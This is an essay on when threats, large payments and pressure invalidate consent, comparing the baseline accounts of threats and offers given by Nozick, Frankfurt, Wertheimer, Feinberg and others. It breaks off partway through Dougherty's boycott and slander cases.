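# When Threats, Large Payments and Pressure Invalidate Consent

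## What consent does and what can defeat it

Consent is permission for someone to do what they would normally have a duty not to do. Healey (2022), in *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding*, lists medical treatment, affection, contact sports, haircuts, and the use of other people's property and personal information as things people consent to. If people's rights over their bodies and belongings only let them keep others out, they could never play football, get a hug or see a dentist. Consent lets them make an exception for a particular person and purpose.

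Philosophers usually describe consent as releasing someone from a duty, and consent is valid when it succeeds in doing so. A hairdresser has a duty to every passer-by not to cut their hair, and a customer who asks for a trim releases the hairdresser from that duty. If a customer instead agrees to an avant-garde cut because the hairdresser has threatened them with the scissors, the hairdresser still has the duty and acts wrongly by cutting, according to Dougherty (2019) in *Why does duress undermine consent?*. The customer's consent is invalid even if they use the same words and the cut turns out well.

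Healey (2018) argues in *Consent, Rights, and Reasons for Action* that when X gives valid consent to Y's doing something, X cancels a duty that Y owes to X not to do it, a duty that rests on one of X's rights. Y then has permission as far as X is concerned, but this does not settle whether Y ought to do it. Healey imagines two surgeons who give each other voluntary, informed consent to sex, and who have it when both should be in the operating theatre saving a patient's life. The surgeons do not wrong each other, but they seriously wrong the patient.

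Valid consent may not remove every duty between the two people involved. A patient who agrees to either of two operations releases the surgeon from the duty not to perform them, but the surgeon still owes the patient a duty of care, and breaches it by choosing the operation that is probably worse. So an agreement can be harsh or unfair even if the consent to it was valid. To show that the consent failed, one has to show that the original duty still applies.

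### The act of consenting and its validity

A person consents by doing something, such as saying yes, signing, nodding or holding out an arm. Whether that consent is valid is a separate question. In *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, Millum and Bromwich (2018) call the act a token of consent. They hold that it is valid consent to something if and only if, by performing it, the person waives their right against that thing. Sometimes a person says yes without giving even a token of consent. In one of their examples, Daria thinks she is proposing to kiss Ezra, but Ezra thinks she is asking whether he is warm enough, and he says yes. Ezra has not consented to anything, whereas the customer facing the scissors has consented and knows to what. A signed form is good evidence that someone performed the act of consenting, but much weaker evidence that the consent is valid.

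Not everyone separates the act of consent from its validity. The contract-law thesis behind Maastricht University's *What is coercion?* (2025) treats consent as a joint action, which some circumstances make impossible. If one person orders another to consent to selling a car and the other obeys, the "consent" adds nothing to the order, because obeying and consenting exclude each other. On a view like this, the threatened customer may never have consented. This changes little for the hairdresser, since the duty stands either way. One advantage of the usual vocabulary is that it keeps Ezra's misunderstanding separate from the customer's fear.

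A person can also act blamelessly on consent that may not be valid. Millum and Bromwich describe a doctor who asks a patient, Vincent, whether she may put a needle into his arm for a muscle biopsy. He agrees, picturing the slim needle used for a blood test. The consent form describes the much wider one she will use, and she offers to show him the equipment, but he doesn't look. He would have refused if he had known. Millum and Bromwich think it plausible that she does nothing wrong by going ahead, since she has no reason to suspect his mistake. They treat the validity of his consent as a separate problem.

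Philosophers and lawyers generally hold that valid consent requires competence, information and voluntariness. Competence is the capacity to make one's own decisions, which small children and very drunk adults lack. Information is harder to measure, and writers disagree about how much a person has to understand. Miguel, another patient described by Millum and Bromwich, joins a trial of an experimental cancer vaccine after listening to his oncologist explain the risks. A week later he tells her that it must be safe because she is a doctor. Millum and Bromwich require only that people understand that they are giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what they are agreeing to. Voluntariness means, roughly, that the decision is the person's own and free of the wrong kind of pressure. The main difficulty is saying which kind is wrong. Kiener (2023), in *Voluntary Consent*, names coercion,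 manipulation, abusive relationships and the lack of any acceptable alternative as the cases where it is hard to tell whether consent is voluntary.

The Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes, has a similar list. In the passage that Lumen Learning reprints, consent is ineffective if the person giving it is legally incompetent, if youth, mental illness or intoxication makes that person plainly unable to judge, or if force, duress or deception induced the consent. The customer in the hairdresser's chair is competent and informed, and the threat works only because the customer understands it. If the customer's consent is invalid, the reason is that it was not voluntary.

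### Force and pressure on the will

American contract lawyers distinguish physically forcing someone to sign from threatening them until they sign. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of the law that Open Casebook's *Defenses* reproduces, gives the example of A grasping the hand of the weaker B and forcing it to write B's name. B has not agreed to anything, so the contract is void, which means that it never existed. If A instead threatens B until B signs, B has acted, and the contract is voidable, which means that B may cancel it or keep it. B can later ratify a contract signed under a threat, but not a void one. An innocent third person who buys property from A may also get good title if A obtained it by a threat, but not if A obtained it by physical compulsion.

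Kiener, in *Coercion*, distinguishes physical from volitional coercion. Under physical coercion, the victim need not act at all. Volitional coercion works through the victim's own decision, as when a robber offers the choice between money and life. Kiener and Patterson (2026), in *Economic duress as contextual disqualification*, think that a threat cannot deprive its victim of free will, although courts have sometimes written as if it did. Someone at gunpoint still weighs reasons and makes a deliberate choice, and handing over the wallet is usually a sensible one.

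The idea that people who give in to threats still choose to do so is old. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, Aquinas held that violence can make what a person does involuntary but that fear of violence does not. Hobbes went on to conclude that covenants made out of fear are valid. Few people now accept that conclusion, and Bajaj and Tomlin (2023) report in *Consenting Under Coercion* that everyone agrees that consent is invalid when one person coerces another into doing something with or for the coercer. But the idea that the victim chooses has survived. If it is right, something other than the absence of a choice must explain why the consent is invalid.

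A coercer changes what will happen if the other person refuses, while a deceiver changes what that person believes. Noggle, in *Manipulative Actions*, describes manipulation as leading people astray by adjusting the "psychological levers" of belief, desire and emotion. Coercion differs from this because a threat can work on someone who is thinking clearly. These categories can overlap: a robber with a toy gun both deceives and coerces. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, thinks philosophers still lack a broad theory of manipulation.

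### Threats, payments and desperate situations

A defeater is a fact about how someone obtained consent that makes the consent invalid. Threats are the clearest candidate. A threat is, roughly, a proposal to make someone worse off if they refuse. In the example Dougherty uses most, Bully threatens to smash Victim's glasses unless Victim agrees to be pinched, and Victim agrees only to save the glasses. Hardly anyone thinks this consent makes it permissible for Bully to pinch Victim.

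Very large payments are a more doubtful case. Suppose a drug company offers a student a year's wages to take an untested compound for a fortnight. The student can refuse and be as well off as before. But that much money may overwhelm the student's judgement or make refusal unrealistic, a problem research ethicists call undue inducement. According to Kiener, the offers that medical ethicists discuss most include payments for kidneys and egg cells, and payments to trial participants who have no other way of meeting their basic needs.

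Some people are already desperate when they receive an offer. In April 1942, in wartime Greece, Eugenia Demotsis needed money to support her family and could not get at her funds in America. She borrowed 500,000 drachmas from George Batsakis and signed a promise to repay 2,000 US dollars with 8 per cent interest. By her account the drachmas were worth 25 dollars. A Texas trial court awarded Batsakis 750 dollars plus interest, and in 1949 the appeal court raised the principal to the full 2,000. Nothing in the judgment suggests that Batsakis threatened her. The judges treated her defence as a complaint that she had received too little, and held that a poor bargain does not void a contract. They did not discuss whether her circumstances had made her agreement involuntary.

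Pressure alone does not defeat consent. If it did, very few agreements would be valid. Maastricht University's summary gives the example of buying a pencil, where the buyer is under pressure because they want one and the shopkeeper because they need money.

### What "no choice" can mean

A person who consents could have refused, however awful the result. People often excuse a signature by saying that the signatory had no choice, but this is hardly ever literally true of someone who consented. It is literally true of B, who had no alternative at all because A forced B's hand across the page.

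More often the speaker means that there was no acceptable alternative. A patient with cancer may have to choose between chemotherapy and an early death. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer, whom Kiener and Patterson quote, used this example to argue that dire circumstances do not by themselves invalidate consent. Someone with cancer wants the power to authorise treatment, and someone close to starvation wants the power to accept an unattractive job. Calling their consent invalid would take away that power when they most need it. The argument seems convincing for the patient but less so for Demotsis. If courts refused to enforce loans like hers, she might have found better terms or no loan at all, and how well the argument applies to her depends a good deal on which would have happened.

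A speaker may also mean that somebody wrongly denied the person an alternative. Dougherty points out that a threat takes away the combined option of refusing and escaping the penalty. Victim is entitled to keep the glasses without being pinched, and Bully has made that impossible. The cancer patient would like to refuse chemotherapy and live, but nobody has taken that option away.

A wrongful threat may not invalidate consent if the person threatened has an acceptable way out. Kiener mentions a threat to break a person's windows unless they consent to something. The threat is wrongful, but it may not be serious enough to invalidate the consent, because the person may have some other escape or be able to demand compensation if the windows are broken. Under the Restatement, a contract is voidable for duress only if the threat was improper and the victim had no reasonable alternative. Two of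 its illustrations differ only in whether the buyer had such an alternative. In both, a supplier improperly threatens to withhold goods it has already contracted to sell unless the buyer agrees to a higher price. The buyer may cancel the increase if it urgently needs the goods and has tried without success to find substitutes, but must pay it if it could have found substitutes and never tried.

How bad an alternative must be to leave someone with no choice also depends on what the other side demands. On Wertheimer's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, someone threatened with a beating might have no choice but to sign a contract, but would still have a choice about whether to commit murder.

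### Why validity matters in practice

For much of medical history, doctors had little need to ask what makes consent valid. Eyal (2025), in *Informed Consent*, describes how the doctrine of informed consent replaced the assumption that the doctor knows best over the 20th century. Once a patient's agreement is what makes an operation permissible, it matters why the patient agreed. A man may give his sister a kidney because he wants to, or because his family would never forgive a refusal. Kiener adds the case of sex offenders who can leave prison early if they consent to chemical castration.

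In contract, mutual benefit cannot distinguish a fair bargain from a robbery. People commonly assume that two parties who agree to a deal must both gain from it, but according to Maastricht University's summary, a robbery meets this standard too, since the thief gets the money and the victim gets to live. Mutual benefit also doesn't help with the harder case of someone who takes a sweatshop job because they have no better option.

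Sex without valid consent is a grave wrong, and a court cannot undo it as it can cancel a sale. Historically, people mostly failed to ask for consent to sex. Healey notes that until fairly recently, many believed a husband did not need his wife's consent.

Medical researchers ask people to accept risks largely for the benefit of others. Miguel, for example, had very little chance of benefiting from his trial, an early test called a Phase 1 study. The Nuremberg Code, written in response to Nazi experiments, required the subject's voluntary consent, but "voluntary" is hard to apply in some settings, such as prison. Inmates live under the control of guards, and Kiener reports the worry that they may come to feel unable to refuse any request, even if nobody has threatened them.

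## Telling a threat from an offer

Bully's proposal about the glasses is plainly a threat, and the drug company's proposal to the student is plainly an offer. These cases are easy because everyone can see what would have happened otherwise. Victim would have kept the glasses, and the student would have gone without the money. Sometimes it is much harder to say what "otherwise" means. The philosopher Robert Nozick drew attention to such cases in his 1969 paper "Coercion", and most later writers have started from his analysis.

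### Nozick's conditions

Nozick looked for conditions that hold whenever one person, P, coerces another, Q, into not doing some act A, and only then. He meant them to cover making people do things as well. In a case of coerced consent, A is the act of refusing. He began with a definition by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré and mended it with a series of counterexamples. In the reconstruction that the course handout *Coercion: Nozick* (2026) gives, P coerces Q into not doing A if and only if:

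1. P knowingly threatens to bring about some consequence if Q does A.
2. With that consequence attached, A is a substantially less eligible choice for Q.
3. Part of P's reason for attaching the consequence is that it makes A worse for Q.
4. Q does not do A.
5. Part of Q's reason for not doing A is to avoid the consequence or make it less likely.
6. Q knows that P has made the threat.
7. Q would actually suffer by doing A and incurring the consequence, and would not merely fail to get what A was for.

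P coerces Q only if Q knows about the threat. Suppose P shouts "One more step, and you are dead!", meaning to shoot, but Q takes this for a warning about a loose rock overhead and stops. Q stopped out of caution, so P did not coerce Q. The threat must also be the reason Q complies. Kiener describes a robbery victim who thinks the gun is a fake and hands over the money out of pity for the robber, not because of the threat.

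P can coerce Q without wanting Q to give in. Suppose a robber has bet a friend that the next victim will refuse, and intends to shoot if that happens. If the victim pays up, the robber loses the bet but has still coerced the victim. So Nozick asks only whether P attached the consequence in order to make refusal worse. Under the last condition, Nozick did not count it as coercion when a listener says "If you say another word, I'll turn my hearing aid off." The speaker now has a reason to stop, since talking has become pointless, but would lose nothing by carrying on.

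The word "substantially" is vague, perhaps unavoidably. Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, imagines someone saying "Your $199 or I'll throw ink on your $200 white blazer." He is unsure whether a person who pays was coerced, and doubts that much precision is possible.

P's reasons also separate threats from warnings. Suppose an employer tells workers that the factory will close if they vote for a union. If the employer would rather stay open and has committed to closing only to deter them, this is a threat. If the employer would close anyway and only wants to let them know, it is a warning. If the employer would close anyway but announces it in the hope of changing the vote, the handout treats the case as disputed. A teacher who tells a lazy student to expect a failing grade is in a similar position. Nozick thought the teacher was only giving a warning, since the teacher did not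 decide on the grade to make laziness less attractive.

Nozick's analysis counts a threat as coercion only if Q gives in, so it rules out unsuccessful coercion. Some writers dislike this because whether Q gives in may depend only on Q's mood that day. The disagreement makes little difference to consent, because someone who defies a threat has not consented to anything.

### Worse off than what?

The whole list depends on the idea of a threat, but a proposal's wording doesn't determine whether it is one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a robber in an alley and a pharmaceutical company could both say "your money or your life". In both cases, what happens next depends on whether the person pays. But the robber's victim was safe before the proposal, while the company's customer was already dying.

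The baseline is the situation against which one judges whether a proposal makes someone better or worse off. Write b for how well the recipient does in that situation, a for how well they do if they agree, and r for how well they do if they refuse. Then:

- a threat has r below b;
- an offer has a above b, and r equal to b;
- a "throffer" has a above b and r below b.

Suppose a robber's victim values keeping the money and staying unharmed at 0 (the baseline, b), losing the money at −1 (accepting, a) and death at −100 (refusing, r). The robber has made a threat because he has made refusing far worse than the baseline. A travel agent who offers to sell a holiday leaves r equal to b, because a customer who refuses goes without the holiday, just as they would have if the agent had never offered it.

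A high price does not turn a sale into a threat. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* describes someone who feels their life will be incomplete without a particular first edition of Mill's *On Liberty*. The owner can ask a high price, but a buyer who walks away is no worse off than before.

"Throffer" is Hillel Steiner's word for a proposal that combines a threat with an offer, such as "do this and I'll give you ten dollars, refuse and I'll kill you". The Stanford Encyclopedia's analysis classifies throffers as threats because it compares only the outcome the recipient likes less with the baseline. This seems reasonable for questions about consent, since the offer of ten dollars doesn't make the death threat any less of a threat.

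Stevens (1988), in *Coercive Offers*, objects that a single baseline cannot sort proposals correctly. Suppose someone proposes to swap a handful of beans for a cow. If the cow is worth 10 to its owner and the beans 1, then a is below b, and the proposal fails the definition of an offer. Yet it is surely still an offer, though a bad one. If the proposer adds "or I will kill you", Stevens thinks the proposal becomes a throffer, but a is still 1 and b is still 10, so the definition makes it a plain threat. He would compare each action with the same action had there been no proposal. Without the proposal, giving up the cow would bring its owner nothing, so getting beans for it is an improvement. Keeping the cow would have been safe but now means death. This method is more exact, but the simpler notation is good enough for proposals that someone might want to accept, as long as one remembers that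 an unattractive offer is still an offer.

A sensible recipient should compare a with r and choose the better, whatever the value of b. The baseline, b, matters for what other people may say about the choice afterwards, including whether it was coerced.

### The slave and the addict

Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events". Each of these words can refer to what usually happens or to what ought to happen. The statistical baseline is what one would normally expect to happen without the proposal, and the moral baseline is what morality requires of the proposer. The two usually coincide. For example, people don't normally shoot strangers for keeping their wallets, and morality requires them not to.

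The statistical and moral baselines give different results in Nozick's slave example. A slave owner beats his slave every morning, for reasons unrelated to anything the slave has done. One day he says that he will not beat the slave tomorrow if and only if the slave now does A. Suppose a beating is worth −10 to the slave, doing A is worth −2, and a morning without either is worth 0. Then agreeing gives a = −2 and refusing gives r = −10. On the statistical baseline, the slave can expect a beating, so b = −10. Refusing leaves the slave at the baseline and agreeing is an improvement of 8, so the proposal is an offer. On the moral baseline, the owner must not beat the slave at all, so b = 0. Refusing now leaves the slave 10 below the baseline, so the proposal is a threat. Most people would say that a slave who does A to escape the beating has acted under a threat, which favours the moral baseline.

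In another of Nozick's cases, the statistical baseline seems to give the better answer. A dealer regularly sells an addict a dose for 20 dollars. Today he refuses the money and will hand over the dose only if the addict beats someone up. Suppose the addict values the dose at 8, losing 20 dollars at −2, and committing the assault at −5. Agreeing gives the addict 3, and refusing gives 0, since there is nobody else to buy from. On an ordinary day the addict would buy the dose and gain 6, so measured against the statistical baseline, the dealer's proposal is a threat. If morality requires the dealer to sell no drugs, the moral baseline is 0 and the same proposal is an offer. Nozick thought it was a threat. He contrasted it with a case in which the police have arrested the usual dealer and a stranger proposes the same exchange. The addict could expect nothing from the stranger, so this proposal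 is an offer.

When the baselines differ, Nozick used the one the recipient prefers. The slave prefers the morally required morning to the usual one, so the moral baseline applies. The addict prefers the usual sale to no sale, so the statistical baseline applies. In terms of payoffs, the rule sets b to the higher of the two values.

It is not obvious why the recipient's wishes should decide this. Michael Gorr asked why they should count only when the baselines diverge, and proposed that they always set the baseline. But people can wish for almost anything. Customers would like free electricity, and if that wish sets the baseline, a company that cuts off people who don't pay is making threats. Gorr added restrictions to avoid such results, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, he still accepted that if Jones strongly disapproves of Smith's watching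 television, Smith coerces Jones by proposing to stop for a fee.

Lyons (1975), in *Welcome Threats and Coercive Offers*, also objected to making the recipient's preference central. His own test, as Zimmerman quotes it, is whether the recipient is rationally reluctant to make the exchange and knows that they either have a right to the thing on easier terms or would have got it on easier terms if the proposer had not seen a chance to trade. The slave has a right not to be beaten, and the addict would have had the usual sale, so Lyons reaches Nozick's answers without asking which course of events anyone prefers. His test also allows for a baker who charges more because flour costs more, since that baker would not have kept selling at the old price anyway.

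Joel Feinberg doubted the baselines themselves. The handout *Coercion, compulsion, force* (2026) describes how he tested several versions of them on a handful of cases. In one, taken from Lyons, a woman cannot pay her mortgage and her banker says he will not foreclose if she sleeps with him. Most people would call this a threat. Yet if we replace the banker and his proposal with an ordinary banker, the bank forecloses, so by comparison the proposal makes her better off. If the bank is also within its rights to foreclose, the moral baseline gives the same result, and Nozick's rule for conflicting baselines does not apply. Imagining the whole episode away works better in the slave case, because it removes the slavery too. Feinberg also tried a narrower comparison, which keeps the actual circumstances and removes only what the proposer plans to do. This gave a more plausible answer about the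 banker but left the slave's routine beatings in place. He concluded that when one of these standards gives the right verdict, it does so "accidentally rather than necessarily". Wysocki (2021) began searching for the right baseline with some optimism and ended up just as sceptical.

### Frankfurt's merchant

If we judge proposals by past habits, some price rises count as threats, which is hard to believe. Suppose a loaf is worth 10 to a customer and the price goes up from 3 to 6. Buying it used to leave the customer 7 better off and now leaves them 4 better off. If there is no other shop, refusing leaves them with 0. Both outcomes are below the statistical baseline of 7, so by that standard the merchant has made a threat. Nozick's rule gives the same result, because the customer prefers the old price. As *Coercion: Frankfurt* (2026) explains, Harry Frankfurt argued in 1973 that the merchant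 is merely making a poorer offer.

Frankfurt compared the proposal with what would have happened if the proposer had not intervened at all. Without the merchant's contribution, the customer has no loaf, so b is 0. Refusing leaves the customer at 0 and buying at the new price leaves them at 4, so the proposal is an offer. A robber's proposal still counts as a threat, because without the robber the victim keeps both their money and their life.

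The test has difficulty with some threats to withhold a contribution. Stevens gives the example of a parent who tells a child that there will be no pocket money if the misbehaviour continues. Without the parent's contribution there would be no pocket money in any case, so the test classifies this threat as an offer. The reverse problem arises when a magistrate promises not to fine an offender who pleads guilty. Without the magistrate there would be no fine, so the test classifies an apparent offer as a threat.

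Frankfurt saw the problem and added conditions under which withholding a benefit can be a threat. The recipient must depend on the proposer for the benefit, need it to avoid a serious loss of welfare, and face an unfair or improper price. A traveller with magic boots that can carry them instantly out of a robber's reach does not depend on the robber for their life, so the robber's demand is at most an ineffective threat. The dealer who demands an assault is making a threat under these conditions, even though his proposal is an offer under simple subtraction. Stevens thinks it is an offer, because the dealer has only raised his price.

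Stevens accepts that the recipient must depend on the proposer, but he has a counterexample to each of the other conditions. If P owes Q a million dollars and will pay only if Q does something in return, P is threatening not to pay, even if Q is too rich to need the money. And an employer who tells an embezzling worker to stop stealing or lose the job is making a threat, even though the demand is fair. Both examples seem right, which suggests that need and unfairness affect how serious or objectionable a threat is, but that something else makes it a threat.

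Frankfurt wanted to avoid measuring proposals against whatever the proposer happened to do before, but the condition about price creates another problem. To say whether a merchant who controls the only food is making an offer or a threat, we have to know what a fair price would be, which is a moral judgement or close to one.

### Wertheimer's three tests

In his 1987 book *Coercion*, Alan Wertheimer did not expect one baseline to serve every purpose. The handout *Coercion and coercive offers* (2026) sets out three tests he considered. Under the statistical test, the baseline is the recipient's present position projected forward without the proposal. Under the moral test, it is what the recipient has a right to. Under the phenomenological test, it depends on how the recipient sees or feels their situation, which may match neither the facts nor their rights. A tenant who has always taken a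 free parking space for granted may feel threatened when the landlord proposes to charge for it, whatever the lease says.

According to the *Notes*, Wertheimer thought that the right baseline depends on the question being asked. The phenomenological test may be suitable for predicting whether a person will welcome a proposal, but judging whether the proposer acted wrongly, or whether the recipient is responsible for what they did, requires the moral test. For coercion, Wertheimer required both a threat and that the recipient have no reasonable choice but to give in.

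The moral test also has awkward cases, and Stevens points to blackmail. One blackmailer threatens to tell the newspapers about an affair, and another threatens to tell the police about an attempt to pervert the course of justice. Suppose the affair ought to stay private and an honest citizen ought to report the crime. Then exposure is part of the criminal's moral baseline, and the proposal to keep quiet for money makes the criminal better off than morality requires. On the moral test alone this is an offer, yet people call both proposals threats without asking which secret the blackmailer ought to keep. Nozick's rule does better here if the blackmailer would otherwise have said nothing, because the criminal prefers silence.

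### A swimmer and a donor

Suppose a swimmer is drowning and a passer-by proposes a rescue for $10,000. Say the swimmer values drowning at −100, a rescue at that price at −10, and a free rescue at 0. Agreeing then gives the swimmer −10 and refusing gives −100, whichever baseline one uses.

If nobody else is around, the swimmer would normally drown, so b is −100 on the statistical baseline and the proposal is an offer. Nozick noticed that this depends on local habits. Where people routinely rescue swimmers, b is 0, and someone who asks for money first is making a threat. On the moral baseline, b is 0 and the proposal is a threat if the passer-by owes the swimmer an easy and safe rescue. The *Notes* leave open whether refusing an easy rescue violates the swimmer's rights, as throwing the swimmer overboard would. If it does not, b is −100 and the passer-by can demand an exorbitant sum without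 making a threat.

A withdrawn benefit gives nearly the opposite pattern. Lyons discusses a donor who has supported a college for years and now says the money will stop unless the college admits more women. The donor has no obligation to give, and we may suppose that admitting more women is just. If the trustees value the gift at 10 and the change at −3, agreeing gives them 7 and refusing gives them 0. This is a threat compared with the 10 they usually receive, but an offer compared with what the donor owes them, which is nothing.

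| Baseline | Swimmer, if the passer-by has a duty to help | Swimmer, if there is no duty | Donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical | Offer, unless rescue is routine | Offer, unless rescue is routine | Threat |
| Moral | Threat | Offer | Offer |
| Nozick's rule | Threat | Offer, unless rescue is routine | Threat |
| Frankfurt's subtraction alone | Offer | Offer | Offer |
| Frankfurt's subtraction with his added conditions | Threat, if the price is unfair | Threat, if the price is unfair | Offer, if the demand is fair |
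| Phenomenological | Threat, if the swimmer was counting on help | Threat, if the swimmer was counting on help | Threat, if the trustees were counting on the money |

Zimmerman agrees with Lyons that the donor is making a coercive threat, and uses the case to argue against Frankfurt. The case is an equally strong objection to relying on the moral baseline alone, though it will be less persuasive to someone who thinks donors may attach whatever conditions they like. Nozick's rule fits the common reaction to the donor, but it does so by treating any habit the recipient likes as a baseline, which was also the problem in the merchant case.

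### How mistreatment lowers the baseline

The statistical baseline depends on past treatment, so a person who mistreats someone for long enough can make a later threat count as an offer. On the first morning, before the slave owner has beaten anyone, b is 0, so "do A or I will beat you" is a threat. After a year of daily beatings, b is −10, and the same words with the same payoffs count as an offer, even though the slave is no freer to refuse.

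A proposal can change gradually from a threat to an offer. Suppose the owner has beaten the slave on a fraction p of past mornings, and let b be the value of an average morning, −10p. Refusing still gives −10 and agreeing −2. If p is at most a fifth, agreeing is no better than b, so the proposal is only a threat. If p is between a fifth and 1, agreeing is better than b but refusing is worse, so the proposal is a throffer. If p is 1, refusing is no worse than b, and the proposal is an offer. An owner who beats his slave on half of all mornings is therefore still threatening him, while one who beats him every morning is not. It would be very odd if the more brutal owner had the better claim to the slave's valid consent.

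A broken promise, like violence, can lower what a person expects and so make a threat count as an offer. Lyons describes a man who has owed money for so long that his creditor no longer expects to be paid. When the creditor pleads one last time, the debtor proposes to pay if the creditor first does a disagreeable job for him. Compared with what normally happens by then, this is an offer. On the day the debt fell due, when the creditor still expected payment, the same proposal would have been a threat.

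Stevens shows that adding a single sentence may be enough to turn a threat into an offer. In one version of his example, a highwayman points a gun at a traveller and says "Your money or your life", which is a threat. In another, he first says "I am going to kill you" and only later, still pointing the gun, "Your money or your life". By then the traveller expects to die and is glad of the chance to pay. Judged against that expectation, the highwayman has made an offer, because he has given the traveller a new option. Stevens thinks this does nothing to excuse the highwayman.

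One could reply that the baseline should be the traveller's situation before the highwayman spoke. That works for the traveller, who was safe then, but someone born into slavery may never have been safe. The moral baseline avoids this problem because the owner has a duty not to beat the slave, however often he has done so before. Zimmerman prefers to keep the statistical baseline, concede that the owner is making an offer, and explain that it coerces because of what the owner prevents the slave from having.

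## Must pressure be wrongful to invalidate consent?

On the moral baseline, we can't say whether a slave owner has threatened a slave until we know what he owes the slave. Moralised accounts go further and hold that a proposal coerces only if it is wrongful. Many people would instead say that the owner's proposal is wrong because it is coercive. The disagreement matters for consent because two people can face the same pressure and equally bad alternatives even if only one of them is wronged. If pressure alone invalidates consent, the verdict should be the same for both.

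### Wertheimer's two conditions

Wertheimer's theory is the best-known moralised account. In his version for sexual consent, which Ferzan (2018) quotes in *Consent and Coercion*, A coerces B if A proposes to make B worse off than the moral baseline unless B agrees, and if it is reasonable for B to agree rather than suffer the consequences.

A cancer patient has every reason to agree to chemotherapy, but the doctor does not coerce the patient, because the doctor is not proposing to take away anything the patient has a right to. Ferzan borrows the opposite case from Heidi Malm. A man tells his girlfriend that he will kill her goldfish unless she has sex with him. He has no right to kill her pet, but Ferzan thinks a person of ordinary firmness would let the fish die. On Wertheimer's test, he has not coerced her, even if she gives in.

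Kiener and Patterson describe the reasonableness requirement as an entitlement to give in. Applying it means judging how much pressure we can fairly expect people to withstand, which is also a moral judgement. Wertheimer dealt separately with coercers who exploit unreasonable fears.

Nozick's drug dealer case seemed to count against the moral baseline, since nobody has a duty to sell drugs. Wertheimer was less sure, because he thought the dealer might owe a regular customer the usual dose at the usual price, even within an immoral relationship. This gives the more plausible verdict, but it makes the moral baseline depend partly on past dealings, which was also the problem with the statistical baseline.

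### Pressure and power without wrongness

Feinberg tried to describe coercion without first asking whether the coercer acts wrongly. In the conditions Ferzan quotes, A demands B's consent, threatens an unwelcome consequence if B refuses, and gives B some evidence that the threat is credible. Unless A is bluffing, A has also taken control of B's options, so B cannot both refuse and escape the consequence. B understands this and gives in at least partly out of fear.

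Feinberg also measured how bad the victim's alternatives are. Write d for the cost of meeting the demand and t for the cost of the threatened consequence. Then:

- the coercive pressure is t − d;
- the coercive burden is t + d.

If losing a wallet is a harm of 1 and death a harm of 100, a robber's victim faces a pressure of 99, the difference between the two, and a burden of 101, their sum. Kiener and Patterson apply this distinction to a case in which both options are disastrous. A manufacturer urgently needs a machine part to fulfil a government contract, and its regular supplier demands five times the usual price. Suppose that paying would be a harm of 60 and missing the deadline a harm of 65. The pressure is only 5, so either choice would be reasonable, but the burden is 125. Kiener and Patterson think the supplier is plainly coercing the manufacturer, and that courts would be wrong to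 find coercion only when refusing would be unreasonable.

Their example shows that a victim may have two reasonable choices, both terrible, but it is less clear that the supplier's conduct invalidates the manufacturer's consent. If a worldwide shortage had raised the price fivefold, the pressure and the burden would be the same, and hardly anyone would think the sale invalid. The consent's validity seems to depend on whether the supplier may charge this much, and we cannot determine that from Feinberg's numbers.

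Another way to avoid moral judgements is to look at the coercer's power. In *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, Anderson (2010) complains that most philosophers since Nozick have treated coercion as pressure on the victim's will. An older tradition started from grabbing, handcuffing and imprisoning people. On Anderson's account, coercion is the use of power to broadly restrict what someone else can do, and threats are one way of exploiting that power.

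Suppose Smith threatens to smash Jones's car with a sledgehammer unless Jones pays him $50. Anderson asks whether Jones could lock the car in a garage or hit back, whether the police would deter Smith, and what Smith would gain by smashing the car after Jones refused. If Jones could easily resist the threat, Smith has not coerced him, even if Jones pays. A robber with a toy gun does coerce his victim, because other robbers have shot people who refused. Anderson compares this robber to a free rider, since his bluff relies on a reputation that others have built.

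We can find out most of this without deciding whether anyone has acted wrongly. But Anderson is mainly interested in how states and other powerful agents control people, and his account is harder to apply to a single act of consent. He counts a law against murder as coercive even if everyone who obeys it would have refrained from murder without it. He also accepts that contractual duress depends partly on legal norms.

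### "Drop the gun or I shoot"

Suppose a gunman is robbing a passer-by when a police officer orders him to drop the gun or be shot. The officer's method is much the same as the gunman's. In an earlier article, *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, Anderson considers three possible verdicts:

1. The officer's threat is wrong to some degree, and this is why it is coercive.
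2. The threat is justified, so it is not coercive.
3. The threat is coercive, but not because of anything wrong with it.

Anderson rejects (1) because threats made to defend other people are usually not even partly wrong. Some moralised theorists accept (2). Cheyney Ryan, for example, thought it absurd to say that someone who threatens to kill a rapist in self-defence coerces the rapist. Anderson replies that this is justified coercion. Most people would readily call the same threat coercive if it were made to stop someone jumping a queue, although the queue-jumper is also in the wrong.

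His main objection to (2) concerns the state's claim to a monopoly on coercion. The state may forbid a private association to impose its aims on others, even if those aims are as good as the state's, apparently because the association would be using coercion. He charges moralised accounts with circularity, since if we must show that a threat is wrong before we can call it coercive, we can't also say it is wrong because it is coercive.

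The usual reply is that there are two different wrongs. We know without any theory of coercion that shooting the passer-by would violate a right to life. We can therefore say that the gunman's proposal is coercive because of what he threatens to do, and that taking the wallet is wrong because he obtained it by coercion. This seems to answer the charge for ordinary robberies, but it does not help when the threatened act would be permissible, as in blackmail.

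The police case is more useful for understanding the word "coercion" than for understanding consent. The officer may disarm the gunman whether or not he agrees, so it doesn't matter whether his agreement is valid. *Coerced Consent with an Unknown Future* (Dougherty 2020) gives a more useful example, in which a coach threatens to drop a player from the team unless the player takes a steroids test. The player agrees only in order to stay on the team, but the consent seems valid because the coach is entitled to make this threat. If we call the threat coercion, then coercion does not always invalidate consent, and we still have to explain when it does.

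### The boycott and the slander

Two of Dougherty's cases pose a difficulty for the view that pressure alone explains why consent is invalid. A customer called Uncool wants to enter the VIP area of a struggling club. In *Boycott*, Uncool threatens to stop coming, which would cost the club $1,000 in profit. In *Slander*, Uncool threatens to spread false rumours, which would also cost it $1,000. The owner lets Uncool in each time because the club cannot afford the loss.

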